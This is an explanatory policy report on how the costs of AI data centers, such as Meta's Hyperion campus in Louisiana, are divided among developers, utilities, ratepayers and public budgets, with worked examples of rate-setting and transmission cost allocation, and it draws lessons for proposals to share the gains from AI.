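# Who pays for AI data centers, and what that record implies for proposals to share the gains from AI

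## The costs of an AI data center and the people who may bear them

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used data centers for decades to store files, serve web pages and process payments. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made them larger. Training and running a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips working together, and a single AI campus can now need a gigawatt of power or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A customer that big needs new power plants, high-voltage lines and substations, which reduce the voltage to a level the customer can use. States often also offer tax concessions to attract the project.

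The developer does not pay for all of this, at least not at first, and the dispute is over who pays in the end. A utility delivers electricity in an area, usually without a competitor. Some utilities are public bodies or cooperatives, but many are private firms with shareholders. Since their customers cannot go elsewhere, a state regulator, often called a public service commission, decides what a private utility may build and how much it may charge. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a regulated electricity bill, including households, small businesses and factories. A data center that buys from the utility is a ratepayer too, so the dispute is about how to divide the total cost between the data center and other ratepayers.

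### One campus, from announcement to operation

Meta is building one of the largest AI campuses, called Hyperion, in Richland Parish, a rural county in northeastern Louisiana. Construction is still under way, so the outcome is not yet known, but the deals are unusually well documented.

Meta announced its Louisiana data center in December 2024 as a $10 billion investment on 2,250 acres (Fortune, 2026). *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plan has since grown from 2 gigawatts to 5. The budget has passed $50 billion. Meta pays for the land, the buildings and the servers, with help from Louisiana on the servers. Louisiana Economic Development, the state's investment agency, expected the company to use a new program that rebates state and local sales tax on data center equipment.

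The electricity has to come from Entergy Louisiana, the local utility. In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy build three gas-fired plants with a combined 2,262 megawatts for $3.2 billion, along with a 500-kilovolt line and a substation. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The industrial groups had reason to object because big electricity users would share in any cost that Meta did not cover.

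Entergy puts up the money for these plants, and Meta has agreed by contract to cover their revenue requirement, as Xie and colleagues explain. The revenue requirement is the yearly sum a regulator lets a utility collect for operating costs, taxes, depreciation and a return on its investment. Meta therefore pays for the plants much as a tenant pays for a building, in installments and for as long as the contract runs.

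Some of the first phase falls outside that arrangement. The Center Square, a news service that reviewed the filings, put the cost of the infrastructure at more than $3 billion and ratepayers' share at $470 million, which includes a 60-mile transmission line. Meta has committed to pay for the remaining upgrades, and for its share of the load, for 15 years. It is also building six substations of its own.

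In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants, with a combined capacity of more than 5,200 megawatts, according to T&D World's *Entergy Louisiana Announces Additional Agreement with Meta*. Together with the first three, they would add more than 30 percent to the state's generating capacity, Fortune reported. The package also includes 240 miles of transmission lines, batteries and upgrades to existing nuclear reactors, all of which Meta will pay for, according to an Entergy statement carried by Insurance Journal (2026). S&P Global put the investment in the new gas plants at $12.9 billion. At that price, a gigawatt of gas capacity costs about $2.5 billion in the second round, compared with $1.4 billion in the first.

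One of the first-round plants already under construction has also gone over its original budget, as Hawkins (2026) reported in November in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*. The wording of the contract determines who pays for an overrun. If Meta owes the plant's actual yearly cost, it pays for the overrun. If Meta owes a sum fixed in advance, the regulator has to divide the excess between Entergy's shareholders and its other customers.

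As of early December 2026 the commission had not yet voted on the seven new plants. The question was due at its December meeting, and landowners and environmentalists were rallying against the plan, according to Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*

Utilities carry so much of the early spending largely because of timing. Xie and colleagues note that a large data center can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years. A utility that waited for the demand before building would be years late, so it builds based on a forecast and a contract.

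The table lists the main things an AI data center needs, using Hyperion's terms where they are public. The rows on local services and nuisance describe what usually applies when there is no special agreement.

| What the project needs or causes | Who pays first | How the cost can reach other people |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, cooling, servers | The developer | Public budgets, through the sales-tax rebate on equipment |
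| Substations on the site | The developer (Meta is building six) | Little, while the developer owns them |
| Power plants | The utility, which the developer repays year by year | Electricity bills, if the payments stop early or fall short |
| Long-distance transmission lines | The utility | Electricity bills, where the regulator spreads the cost over all customers |
| Roads, water and sewer works, emergency services | The state and the locality | Public budgets, if new tax revenue does not cover them |
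| Noise, exhaust, heavy water use | The neighbors | Local nuisance, which no one invoices |

### How costs leave the developer

Costs can leave the developer by three routes: electricity bills, public budgets and local nuisance.

Most of the criticism in Louisiana has been about electricity bills. At the end of November, the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that opposes the gas expansion, argued in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that the campus will draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans and that serving it will probably require more power lines and gas pipelines. The group also argued that heavier dependence on gas exposes every customer to gas prices, and that if demand for AI disappoints, ratepayers would owe the stranded costs, which are the unrecovered costs of equipment that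 a utility built for demand that never arrives or ends early.

Costs can be stranded when a data center's contract is shorter than the life of the plants built to serve it. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review with funding from Google's charitable arm, relays the argument that utilities are building assets that last 40 to 50 years for an industry whose needs nobody can predict that far ahead. If a utility spreads the cost of a $3.2 billion set of plants evenly over 40 years, it will have recovered $1.2 billion when a 15-year contract ends, with $2 billion still to recover. The customer may well renew, or other customers may need the power by then, but if neither happens, somebody else pays the remaining $2 billion.

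Entergy says the deal makes Meta pay its full cost of service, which consumer groups dispute, S&P Global reported. The two sides are partly talking about different costs. Meta's payments could cover the full cost of the three plants without covering the 60-mile line or a rise in gas prices that affects all of Entergy's customers. The cost of the line is easier to estimate. Entergy Louisiana has more than a million customers, so if they alone paid the $470 million, the average would be under $470 each, before financing costs and spread over decades. That is noticeable but not ruinous, and a household would pay less than the average because factories use far more power.

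A data center can also lower other customers' bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed and the data center can pay part of it. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, though they caution that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that the electricity industry funds. Whether a given project raises or lowers bills depends on the terms of the deal and the grid's spare capacity.

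Data centers cost governments money in forgone tax and in spending on services. The forgone tax may be larger than it looks, because data centers have to replace their equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, energy researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that an AI chip lasts five years. A sales-tax concession that covers replacements therefore applies again each time the firm replaces its chips. Data centers also bring in tax revenue. *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, published by the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, credits construction with higher sales-tax revenue and adds that Meta has supported grants to every school in the district. The agency has reason to stress the gains because its job is to attract investment, and construction revenue ends when construction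 does.

Local nuisance includes the noise, air pollution and strain on water supplies that people near a data center put up with. Watten and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed having a data center near them, and note that many cities and towns have passed moratoriums or resisted projects. Walton (2026) reports in *US data center electricity use could more than double by 2030* that the Kansas Health Institute has described state policy as pulled between the state's economic development and the community's health and environmental concerns. Xie and colleagues report that the AI company OpenAI and the data center builder Crusoe are adding about 360 megawatts of on-site gas turbines at the Stargate campus they are developing in Abilene, Texas. Turbines that the developer buys add less to other people's electricity bills, but they expose people in Abilene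 to exhaust and noise.

Each cost also falls on different people. Entergy Louisiana serves 58 parishes, so customers across most of the state share any cost that enters its rates. Forgone state sales tax affects everyone in Louisiana who relies on the state budget. Noise affects people within a few miles at most. Richland Parish gets most of the construction business and the school grants, so a resident there and a ratepayer at the other end of the state can reasonably reach opposite views of the same contract.

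### The scale of the spending and of the electricity use

Hyperion is large, but it is a small part of what the biggest technology companies have committed to spend. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total is rough because each company reports these commitments differently and some of the money has nothing to do with data centers. The spending is also spread over many years. For 2026 alone, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives expected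 spending of $745 billion.

Some of the leases in Bloomberg's count run for 30 years, twice as long as Meta's commitment to the first-phase grid upgrades in Louisiana, so technology firms do sign long-term contracts when a landlord requires it. Bloomberg also reports that the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they now invest more than their operations bring in. Both remain very profitable, and neither looks likely to default on an electricity bill. Default is a greater concern with smaller developers, which sign such contracts too but have weaker finances.

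Estimates of past electricity use have a firmer basis than estimates of spending. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws, then add the power used by cooling and other equipment. They estimate that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. (One gigawatt running continuously for a year is 8.76 terawatt-hours.) Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent. Pushing every uncertain assumption in the same direction gives a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The most important assumption is how hard the chips work while answering users' requests, and a higher value for it adds more than 20 percent to the central estimate.

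On that central estimate, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The rest would come from other sources, such as new factories and the electrification of buildings and transport. This makes the costs harder to divide, because a regulator can seldom show that data centers alone made a new power plant or regional transmission line necessary.

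Longer-term forecasts have changed substantially. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF projected that data centers would use 20 percent of US power by 2035, with demand of 194 gigawatts, up from the 106 gigawatts it had projected seven months earlier (James 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Recent revisions have all been upward, but growth in demand has slowed before. Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that data center demand grew by 24 percent between 2005 and 2010, then leveled off at under 2 percent of US electricity through 2015, largely because computing and cooling became more efficient. If utilities build for 194 gigawatts and demand reaches only 106, someone will have to pay for the excess equipment.

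### Benefit-sharing, and why infrastructure is a test of it

Benefit-sharing means any arrangement that gives people other than the owners of AI firms a share of the gains from AI. The share may be money, services, cheaper electricity or access to computing. It may be secured by a contract, a law or a company's own promise.

Many proposals to share the gains from AI concern gains that do not exist yet. A windfall clause, for instance, is a binding promise by an AI firm to give away part of any extremely large profits it may one day make. Nobody can check how well such a promise holds, since no firm has yet had to pay. By contrast, firms, governments and the public are already dividing the costs and gains of data centers. Much of that division is recorded in utility contracts, regulators' orders, tax statutes and, since March 2026, a Ratepayer Protection Pledge that the White House issued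 and seven large technology companies signed. Researchers can therefore examine what a company promised to pay, who could enforce the promise, and what happened when costs rose.

The public can in some ways get clear terms more easily on infrastructure than on AI profits. Louisiana has a commission with the legal power to refuse a power plant, and a half-built campus is hard to move, which gives the public some leverage over its owner. AI profits have no such regulator and can cross borders far more easily. If ratepayers and host communities struggle to get clear terms for data centers, that is a reason to expect less from looser promises about profits. Success with data centers would be a weaker guide to sharing profits, because it might depend on the regulator.

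Most of the evidence is American because most of the documented deals are in the United States. Much of it comes from state proceedings in which utilities must file their plans and opponents can contest them. Countries with state-owned utilities, or with national rather than state regulation, may divide the costs differently. The American record also has gaps because many data centers buy electricity under confidential contracts. Rivera Rivota and colleagues relay the complaint that consumer advocates often cannot use these contracts to check whether a data center covers its share.

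## How a utility's costs become household bills

A state commission sets a private utility's prices in a rate case, a proceeding somewhat like a trial. The utility files its accounts and proposes prices, consumer advocates and industrial companies contest them, and the commissioners decide. State law requires them to set "just and reasonable" prices, which means prices that are fair to customers and let investors earn a return. Whether households pay for a data center depends mostly on a few calculations in the rate case.

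### From the utility's costs to a price per kilowatt-hour

The commission starts with the utility's revenue requirement:

> revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

Operating costs include fuel, wages, repairs and power bought from other companies. Depreciation spreads the price of a power plant or a line over the years it will run. The rate base is the money the utility has invested in such equipment, minus the depreciation customers have paid. The allowed return is a percentage the commission sets to cover interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

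Almost all of a utility's profit comes from the last term. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a utility buys power from somebody else, it typically passes the cost on without earning a return. (Beer, Chan and colleagues work for the consultancy E3, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication.) When the utility builds, the rate base grows. If it spends $1 billion on a plant that will last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 8 percent, customers pay $25 million in depreciation and $80 million in return in the first year. The return then falls by $2 million a year as customers pay off the plant. Over 40 years they pay $1.64 billion in return on top of the original $1 billion. Lenders take part of that, and money that arrives in 30 years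 is worth less than money today, but shareholders still gain if the allowed return is higher than what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

By the same arithmetic, a utility that stops building earns less profit every year, because its rate base shrinks. US electricity demand barely grew for two decades, so data centers are very good news for utility shareholders. Southern Company's chief financial officer told investors in 2026 that each gigawatt of capacity for data centers would take roughly $2 billion of new capital, according to *Alabama Power promises data center protections* (2026) by the Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against utilities' political influence. Alabama Power, a Southern subsidiary, had just signed about three gigawatts in one quarter. An 8 percent return on the $6 billion needed to serve them would be $480 million in the first year.

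Next, the commission divides the revenue requirement among classes of customers, usually residential, commercial and industrial. The utility's analysts sort the costs by function (generation, transmission, local distribution, customer service) and then by what drives them. Fuel costs depend on how much energy customers use, so each class pays for fuel in proportion to its kilowatt-hours. Metering and billing costs depend on the number of customers. Power plants and large lines have to be big enough for the hour when the whole system's demand is highest, so commissions often divide their cost according to each class's demand in that hour, called its coincident peak.

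A data center that connects directly to high-voltage lines does not use neighborhood wires and normally pays nothing for them. The dispute is therefore about power plants and high-voltage lines, which everyone shares. Xie and colleagues point out that a traditional rate case does not separate old equipment from new within a class, so a plant that the utility built for a data center goes into the same pool as one from the 1980s.

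Nobody has found a single correct way to divide that pool. Martin and Peskoe (2025) describe the usual process in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper. Industrial customers pay for a study which finds that industrial rates should fall, other groups submit studies that favor their own interests, and the commission picks among them. Commissioners face pressures of their own, since voters elect them in ten states and the governor usually appoints them elsewhere.

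Finally, the utility turns each class's share into a tariff, a published set of prices and terms. Large customers pay a fixed charge, a price for energy and a demand charge for each kilowatt of peak demand. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour, so their share of a new power plant's cost appears as a slightly higher price per kilowatt-hour. The bill does not link that increase to any particular customer.

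### A worked example

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year, meaning costs that do not vary with the amount of electricity it sells. Its households have a coincident peak of 2,000 megawatts (MW), and its other customers have the same. The commission divides all fixed costs in proportion to coincident peak, so households pay half, or $500 million. If there are a million households, each pays $500 a year before fuel.

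A new data center uses 1,000 MW around the clock, which raises the peak to 5,000 MW and lowers the households' share of it from 50 percent to 40 percent. Their bills depend on what the utility has to build. If the new equipment adds $150 million a year, the total is $1,150 million and households pay 40 percent of it, or $460 million. Each household saves $40 a year. If the new equipment adds $400 million a year, the total is $1,400 million and households pay $560 million, or $60 more each a year.

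Household bills rise when the new equipment costs more per MW of the data center's peak demand than the existing system's average, and fall when it costs less. Before the data center arrived, the system cost $0.25 million a year per MW of peak demand ($1,000 million divided by 4,000 MW). If the new equipment costs N million dollars a year and the data center adds L MW of peak demand, the cost per MW becomes (1,000 + N) / (4,000 + L). This is a weighted average of 0.25 and N / L, so it exceeds 0.25 only if N / L does. Here N / L is $0.15 million in the cheap case and $0.40 million in the expensive one, and bills stay the same if the new equipment costs $250 million a year.

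Regulators often put the question differently, asking whether the data center pays at least what it costs to serve, and the same rule can be used to answer it. In the cheap case, the data center pays $230 million toward equipment that added $150 million in costs, and the extra $80 million lowers everyone else's bills. In the expensive case, it pays $280 million toward $400 million in added costs, and the other customers pay the remaining $120 million.

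New plants can cost either more or less per MW than a utility's existing average. With an 8 percent return and a 40-year life, a plant costs customers about 10.5 percent of its price in the first year, before fuel and taxes. Entergy expected to pay $1.4 billion per gigawatt for its first three plants for Meta in Louisiana, which works out to about $0.15 million per MW in that year. The second round, at $2.5 billion per gigawatt, works out to about $0.26 million. If a utility's existing average were $0.25 million, sharing the cost of new plants among all customers would slightly lower the average at the first price and slightly raise it at the second. (Meta has agreed to cover Entergy's plants, so the comparison matters for Louisiana households only if those payments stop or fall short.) Existing averages vary by utility but tend to be low, because the rate base includes old equipment at its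 original price minus depreciation. Xie and colleagues note that new equipment now costs far more than that.

### Using less power in the hour that counts

The example so far assumes that the data center draws full power from the grid during the system's peak, but it may not. The peak usually comes on one of the hottest or coldest days of the year, and a company with good forecasters can guess the hour and switch to its own generators until it has passed. Many data centers already have backup generators. Martin and Peskoe mention an Amazon plan for 600 MW of diesel generators at one site in Minnesota.

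Suppose the data center in the example draws only 200 MW from the grid in the measured hour and 1,000 MW the rest of the time. The measured peak is then 4,200 MW, and households account for 47.6 percent of it. If new equipment has added $400 million a year to the utility's costs, households pay about $667 million. The data center pays $67 million instead of $280 million for the same equipment.

| Case | Total fixed costs | Data center's measured peak | Households pay | Data center pays |
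|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000m | none | $500m | nothing |
| New equipment costs $150m a year | $1,150m | 1,000 MW | $460m | $230m |
| New equipment costs $400m a year | $1,400m | 1,000 MW | $560m | $280m |
| $150m a year, with a cut at the peak | $1,150m | 200 MW | $548m | $55m |
| $400m a year, with a cut at the peak | $1,400m | 200 MW | $667m | $67m |

With a measured peak of 200 MW, households gain only if the new equipment costs less than $50 million a year, so even the cheap project now costs them money.

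Cutting demand at the peak need not hurt other customers. If the utility could count on the cut, it would need to build for only 200 MW. At the same $0.40 million per MW, that would cost $80 million a year, and households would pay about $514 million. Martin and Peskoe say the harm comes when the utility builds for full power and then bills for reduced power. A commission can prevent this by billing the data center for the capacity it reserved or for its highest demand in any month. Martin and Peskoe also say they often cannot tell whether the practice is shifting costs today, because the terms are confidential. The $667 million is therefore a possible result of a billing rule, and nobody outside the utilities knows how often such cost shifts happen.

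### Special contracts

Many data centers pay under a special contract instead of a standard tariff. The utility negotiates the contract with that one customer, and usually the commission has to approve it. The data center pays the contract price, and in the next rate case the utility tries to collect the rest of its revenue requirement from everyone else. In the $400 million case, a contract price of $400 million a year leaves the households' share unchanged at $500 million. A price of $200 million leaves $1,200 million for the other customers, of which households owe $600 million.

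Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data centers' rates, 40 of them about special contracts. They found that commissions frequently approve these contracts in short orders with little analysis. Hardly anyone objects, because a case is expensive to fight and any one contract affects other customers' bills only indirectly. Commissions also tend to grant the utility's request for secrecy automatically, which leaves potential objectors with little information. Commission staff may raise doubts but often lack the time to test the utility's figures.

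Political pressure also favors approval. By the time a contract reaches the commission, the governor may already have announced the project, and the companies make clear that they can go elsewhere. The data center firm QTS told Colorado regulators that utilities would make up about 40 percent of the operating cost of its Aurora campus and that the price of electricity could decide whether a project went ahead. In some states, the law requires very little. Kansas regulators may approve a special rate based on jobs and tax revenue, and a 2024 Mississippi law removed the commission's power to review such contracts with data centers.

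Martin and Peskoe see the estimate of what it costs to serve the customer as the weakest point in the process. In a rate case the utility divides costs among whole classes of customers, but in a contract case it claims to know the cost of serving one customer. It may also measure cost differently in the two cases. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, once argued for long-run costs in rate cases and short-run costs in contract cases. In the worked example, suppose the grid has enough spare capacity that the data center adds only $150 million a year at first, and the big plants come later and raise the total to $400 million. A $200 million contract passes the short-run test because it exceeds the initial cost by $50 million, but a few years later households are paying $600 million.

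The utility also controls most of the information, since it writes the filing, holds the internal records and makes the forecasts. Martin and Peskoe cite a federal audit that found the utility FirstEnergy had recorded lobbying expenses linked to a corruption case as ordinary costs, and so passed them to customers. This had gone unnoticed in rate cases. They also describe an Ohio dispute in which a group of competing electricity suppliers compared two forecasts by the utility AEP. In January 2023 AEP expected 248 MW of data center growth by 2038, and a year later 3,700 MW by 2030. The suppliers' analyst accused AEP of holding information back, though the AI boom may also have surprised AEP, as it did most forecasters.

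Martin and Peskoe's best evidence that a utility intended to shift costs comes from an antitrust suit against Duke Energy. When the developer of a more efficient power plant was competing for Duke's customers, Duke offered one of the larger ones a new contract worth a $325 million discount. Internal documents that surfaced in the suit included a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other ratepayers. The customer was not a data center, and they do not measure a subsidy in any data center contract. In their subtitle, they state that ratepayers are already paying for Big Tech's power, but in the text they write only that the contracts "could be" moving costs to the public. Their review does show that regulators have often approved these deals without the evidence needed to rule out a subsidy.

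### The reply from utilities and the data center industry

The industry's first answer is that regulators are doing their job. In Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*, Lucas Fykes of the Data Center Coalition says state commissions have the authority, expertise and procedures to keep rates fair. Beer and colleagues add that a confidential contract still goes to the regulator, who checks whether the customer's payments cover the cost of serving it. In their view, commissions can fix outdated cost-allocation formulas by revising them more often.

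The industry also argues that data centers make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Aaron Mitchell, a vice president at Georgia Power, told state legislators that building 3,300 MW of new generation for data centers would reduce existing customers' bills. Under the rule above, this is true only if the new capacity costs less per MW than the old average, or if the data centers pay enough to make up the difference. Checking the claim requires knowing both the cost of the new capacity and the price the data centers will pay.

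E3 tried to check such numbers in a study that Beer and colleagues summarize. It compared what Amazon data centers paid at four utilities with the added cost of serving them. The payments covered the cost at every site, with an average surplus of $3.4 million. Martin and Peskoe call overpayment by a data center theoretically possible but unlikely, because a high price would drive the customer away, and the study is evidence that they dismissed it too quickly. But Amazon funded the study, and E3's projection to 2030 did not model how supply and demand would change around Amazon's sites. That omission matters a great deal, because one data center that fits into spare capacity looks like the $150 million case, while ten arriving together may look like the $400 million case.

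Even a data center that lowers average costs may not lower bills for some time. Burgess (2026), in the opinion article *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of asking for rates that combine current costs with older, lower sales figures. In the cheap case, this would mean dividing $1,150 million by the old peak of 4,000 MW. Households would pay $575 million instead of $460 million, and the utility would collect about $288 million more than its revenue requirement once the data center started paying the same rate. The next rate case could correct the rate, but customers do not normally get back what they overpaid. Beer and colleagues also worry about delay and recommend updating the figures as often as possible.

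The two sides also mean different things by a subsidy. Beer and colleagues distinguish a rise in rates from a cost shift, which they say happens only when a customer pays less than the costs it is responsible for. In the $400 million case, every customer, including the data center, pays the same $0.28 million per MW. If each customer is responsible for an equal share per MW, there is no subsidy, although each household pays $60 more. If the data center is responsible for all the equipment that the utility would not otherwise have built, it underpays by $120 million. Both interpretations are based on cost causation, the principle that customers should pay the costs that serving them creates. So a consultant can truthfully report no cost shift in a place where data centers have raised household bills.

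Averaging costs across all customers has some justification. If 500,000 new households had moved in and needed the same equipment, they would have raised everyone's bills in the same way, and regulators have always accepted that. Martin and Peskoe reply that new households are scattered and cannot pay for a power plant in advance, while a data center is one identifiable customer with plenty of money. The older rule also assumed that everyone would benefit from a bigger system. That assumption is hard to defend when a utility builds most of its new capacity for a handful of companies, and Martin and Peskoe's argument is stronger on this point.

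### Who can check the numbers

The dispute over secrecy is clearest in Alabama. Alabama Power says in *How are data center agreements reviewed* that the commissioners, their staff and the state attorney general's office receive the complete contract, and that only the public copy has redactions. It argues that publishing prices would weaken its position in the next negotiation. Since October 1, 2026, state law has required the commission to find that a contract for 150 MW or more can be expected to recover the added cost of serving the data center and to benefit other customers. In the example, where the new equipment costs $400 million, the contract price would have to be above $400 million.

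The public cannot see whether a contract does this. The Energy and Policy Institute found that Alabama Power had blacked out the length, minimum bill and price in three contracts it filed between June and August 2026. The utility told the commission in August that its contracts make customers pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity they reserve, and it argued, correctly, that such a percentage means little without the price. In the example, 80 percent of 1,000 MW brings in $200 million at $0.25 million per MW and $400 million at $0.50 million, so the household class pays $600 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. This is also a reason to publish the price. New state rules followed in October, and Pillion (2026), in *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark*, reports that nearly all observers considered them an improvement, while critics objected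 that the most important numbers were still secret.

Showing the contract to an attorney general partly answers Martin and Peskoe, since someone outside the utility then has the figures. It helps less if the attorney general cannot use them in a hearing. In December 2025, Michigan's commission approved two special contracts for a 1.4-gigawatt AI data center and refused the attorney general's request for a contested case, in which the parties can present evidence and question witnesses. She appealed (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval*, 2026), and so did several environmental groups, whose lawyers were still filing briefs in August 2026, including Earthjustice's *Brief of Appellants* (2026).

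Kentucky has used stricter rules for about 35 years. A utility there may offer a discount only while it has spare generating capacity, which in the example means only when N is small. The discount may last at most five years and at most half the contract, and the price must exceed the added cost of serving the customer. Under these rules, the commission rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not believe the utility's forecasts of market prices. Industrial customers, environmental groups and the attorney general had taken part in the case, so the commission had other evidence to weigh against the utility's. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of the commission, told Floodlight that states need good implementation more than a new system of regulation. Martin and Peskoe would go further and replace special contracts for data centers with standard tariffs.

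Wisconsin has moved partway toward that. In May 2026 its commission approved a one-off contract between the utility Alliant and a Meta subsidiary for a data center in Beaver Dam, but it criticized the deal's secrecy and told Alliant to come back with a standard plan for future data centers (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). It also ordered Alliant to analyze its system with and without Meta's demand (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). That is the comparison between $500 million and either $460 million or $560 million, but Alliant will be making it for a contract the commission has already approved.

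## Who pays for new transmission lines and substations

High-voltage lines are harder to supervise than power plants because federal and state regulators share the job. In most of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the rates that utilities pay to use the transmission grid, which crosses state borders. Each state commission decides how its utilities collect that money from households and businesses. A line that a utility builds for one data center can therefore raise bills in places where the data center buys no electricity.

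### Connections, local upgrades and regional lines

A large data center needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid, usually a short line and a substation, with some of the equipment on the data center's land. It may also need local upgrades, such as heavier wires or a bigger substation a few miles away, if the existing ones cannot carry the extra power. When many large customers connect in one part of the country, the grid may need regional lines to bring in power from farther away.

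Regulators can make the customer who needs this equipment pay for it, which is called direct assignment. Or they can use shared recovery, in which the utility adds the cost to its transmission revenue requirement and everyone who uses its lines, including the data center, pays part of it. The table shows the usual practice in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC.

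| Equipment | Who usually pays in PJM | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The data center's own connection | Often all customers in the utility's area, sometimes the data center | The utility, under transmission rates that FERC approves |
| Local upgrades | All customers in the utility's area | The utility plans them, and FERC approves the rates |
| Regional lines | Utilities across the region, which pass the cost on | PJM plans them, and FERC approves the method for dividing the cost |

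Local projects get less outside scrutiny than regional ones. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), other parties may review and comment on a utility's local plan before it goes into PJM's regional plan. For regional needs, federal rules also require PJM to consider whether a different project would meet the need more efficiently or cheaply.

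Sharing the cost of new lines and substations among all customers has a reasonable basis. Power flows over every available path, so a line that serves one customer can also reduce the load on neighboring lines, and a second data center may later use capacity that the first one paid for. This argument is strongest for regional lines and weak for a substation that serves only one data center. A regulator applying cost causation, the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause, would charge that substation to the data center.

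### How federal and state rules can diverge

Suppose a utility owns a high-voltage network that costs $200 million a year. Its own customers have a peak demand of 4,000 megawatts (MW), and a neighboring cooperative that also uses the network has a peak of 1,000 MW. If the federal rate divides the cost by peak demand, each MW costs $40,000 a year, so the utility owes $160 million and the cooperative $40 million.

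A 1,000 MW data center now signs up with the utility, which spends another $60 million a year on lines and substations to serve it. This brings the network's cost to $260 million a year, spread over 6,000 MW, or about $43,300 per MW. The cooperative's annual bill rises by $3.3 million, though the data center is not its customer. If the data center never opens, the $260 million is spread over only the original 5,000 MW, and the cooperative pays $52 million, $12 million more than before the data center signed up.

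The state commission may have required the data center to promise minimum payments to the utility. Those payments protect the utility's other customers, but they help the cooperative only if the utility subtracts them from the costs used to set its federal rate. Cooperatives and small public utilities raised this problem with FERC. The Kansas commission told FERC that its minimum-payment plan could not protect customers from the cost of regional lines if the expected large loads did not appear. A contract can fix the problem, as when AES Ohio, a utility in Dayton, agreed with Amazon to count the data center's payments toward the utility's federal revenue requirement.

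A state may also divide the cost among customers by a different method from the federal one. With the data center running, the utility in the example owes about $217 million for its 5,000 MW. If the state uses the same peak, households, which draw 2,000 MW, pay $87 million. If it uses an hour when the data center has cut its draw to 200 MW, households pay $103 million. FERC cannot correct this because states have authority over retail rates.

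To charge data centers for their own lines, a state commission also has to know which lines those are. At a meeting of federal and state regulators in February 2026, the chair of Iowa's commission said that when a state cannot see what drives a cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer." FERC acknowledged the problem in PJM, whose website lists each project's cost and main purpose, such as load growth, but does not identify the projects that serve large loads.

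### The Union of Concerned Scientists' count

Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group, went through the local plans that PJM's utilities had filed and tried to pick out the projects that would connect data centers. An appendix to the UCS brief traces the costs from the data center to PJM's regional plan.

Jacobs found $4.3 billion of such projects approved in 2024, according to the group's press release, *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025). Utility Dive put the figure at $4.4 billion. The projects were in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. PA Environment Daily (2025) reported $1.988 billion in Virginia, $1.299 billion in Ohio and $491.8 million for 16 projects in Pennsylvania. Virginia and Ohio therefore account for about three-quarters of the total. Jacobs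 writes in *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* that many individual connections cost between $25 million and $100 million.

Only 5 percent of the projects required the data center to pay for its own connection, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*. Those projects' share of the total cost could be higher or lower. Jacobs blames old rules more than any decision to favor data centers. The rules were not written for 500 MW customers. A typical new data center used to need less than 10 MW, according to the study quoted in Energy Central's *Ratepayers in 7 PJM States Already Paying Billions*, and it connected much as other businesses do.

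The $4.3 billion is the price of building the projects, which customers pay off over decades, although UCS's brief describes it as a cost that utilities passed on to customers in 2024. At the 8 percent return and 40-year life used in the earlier power plant example, customers would pay about $450 million in the first year, before taxes and upkeep.

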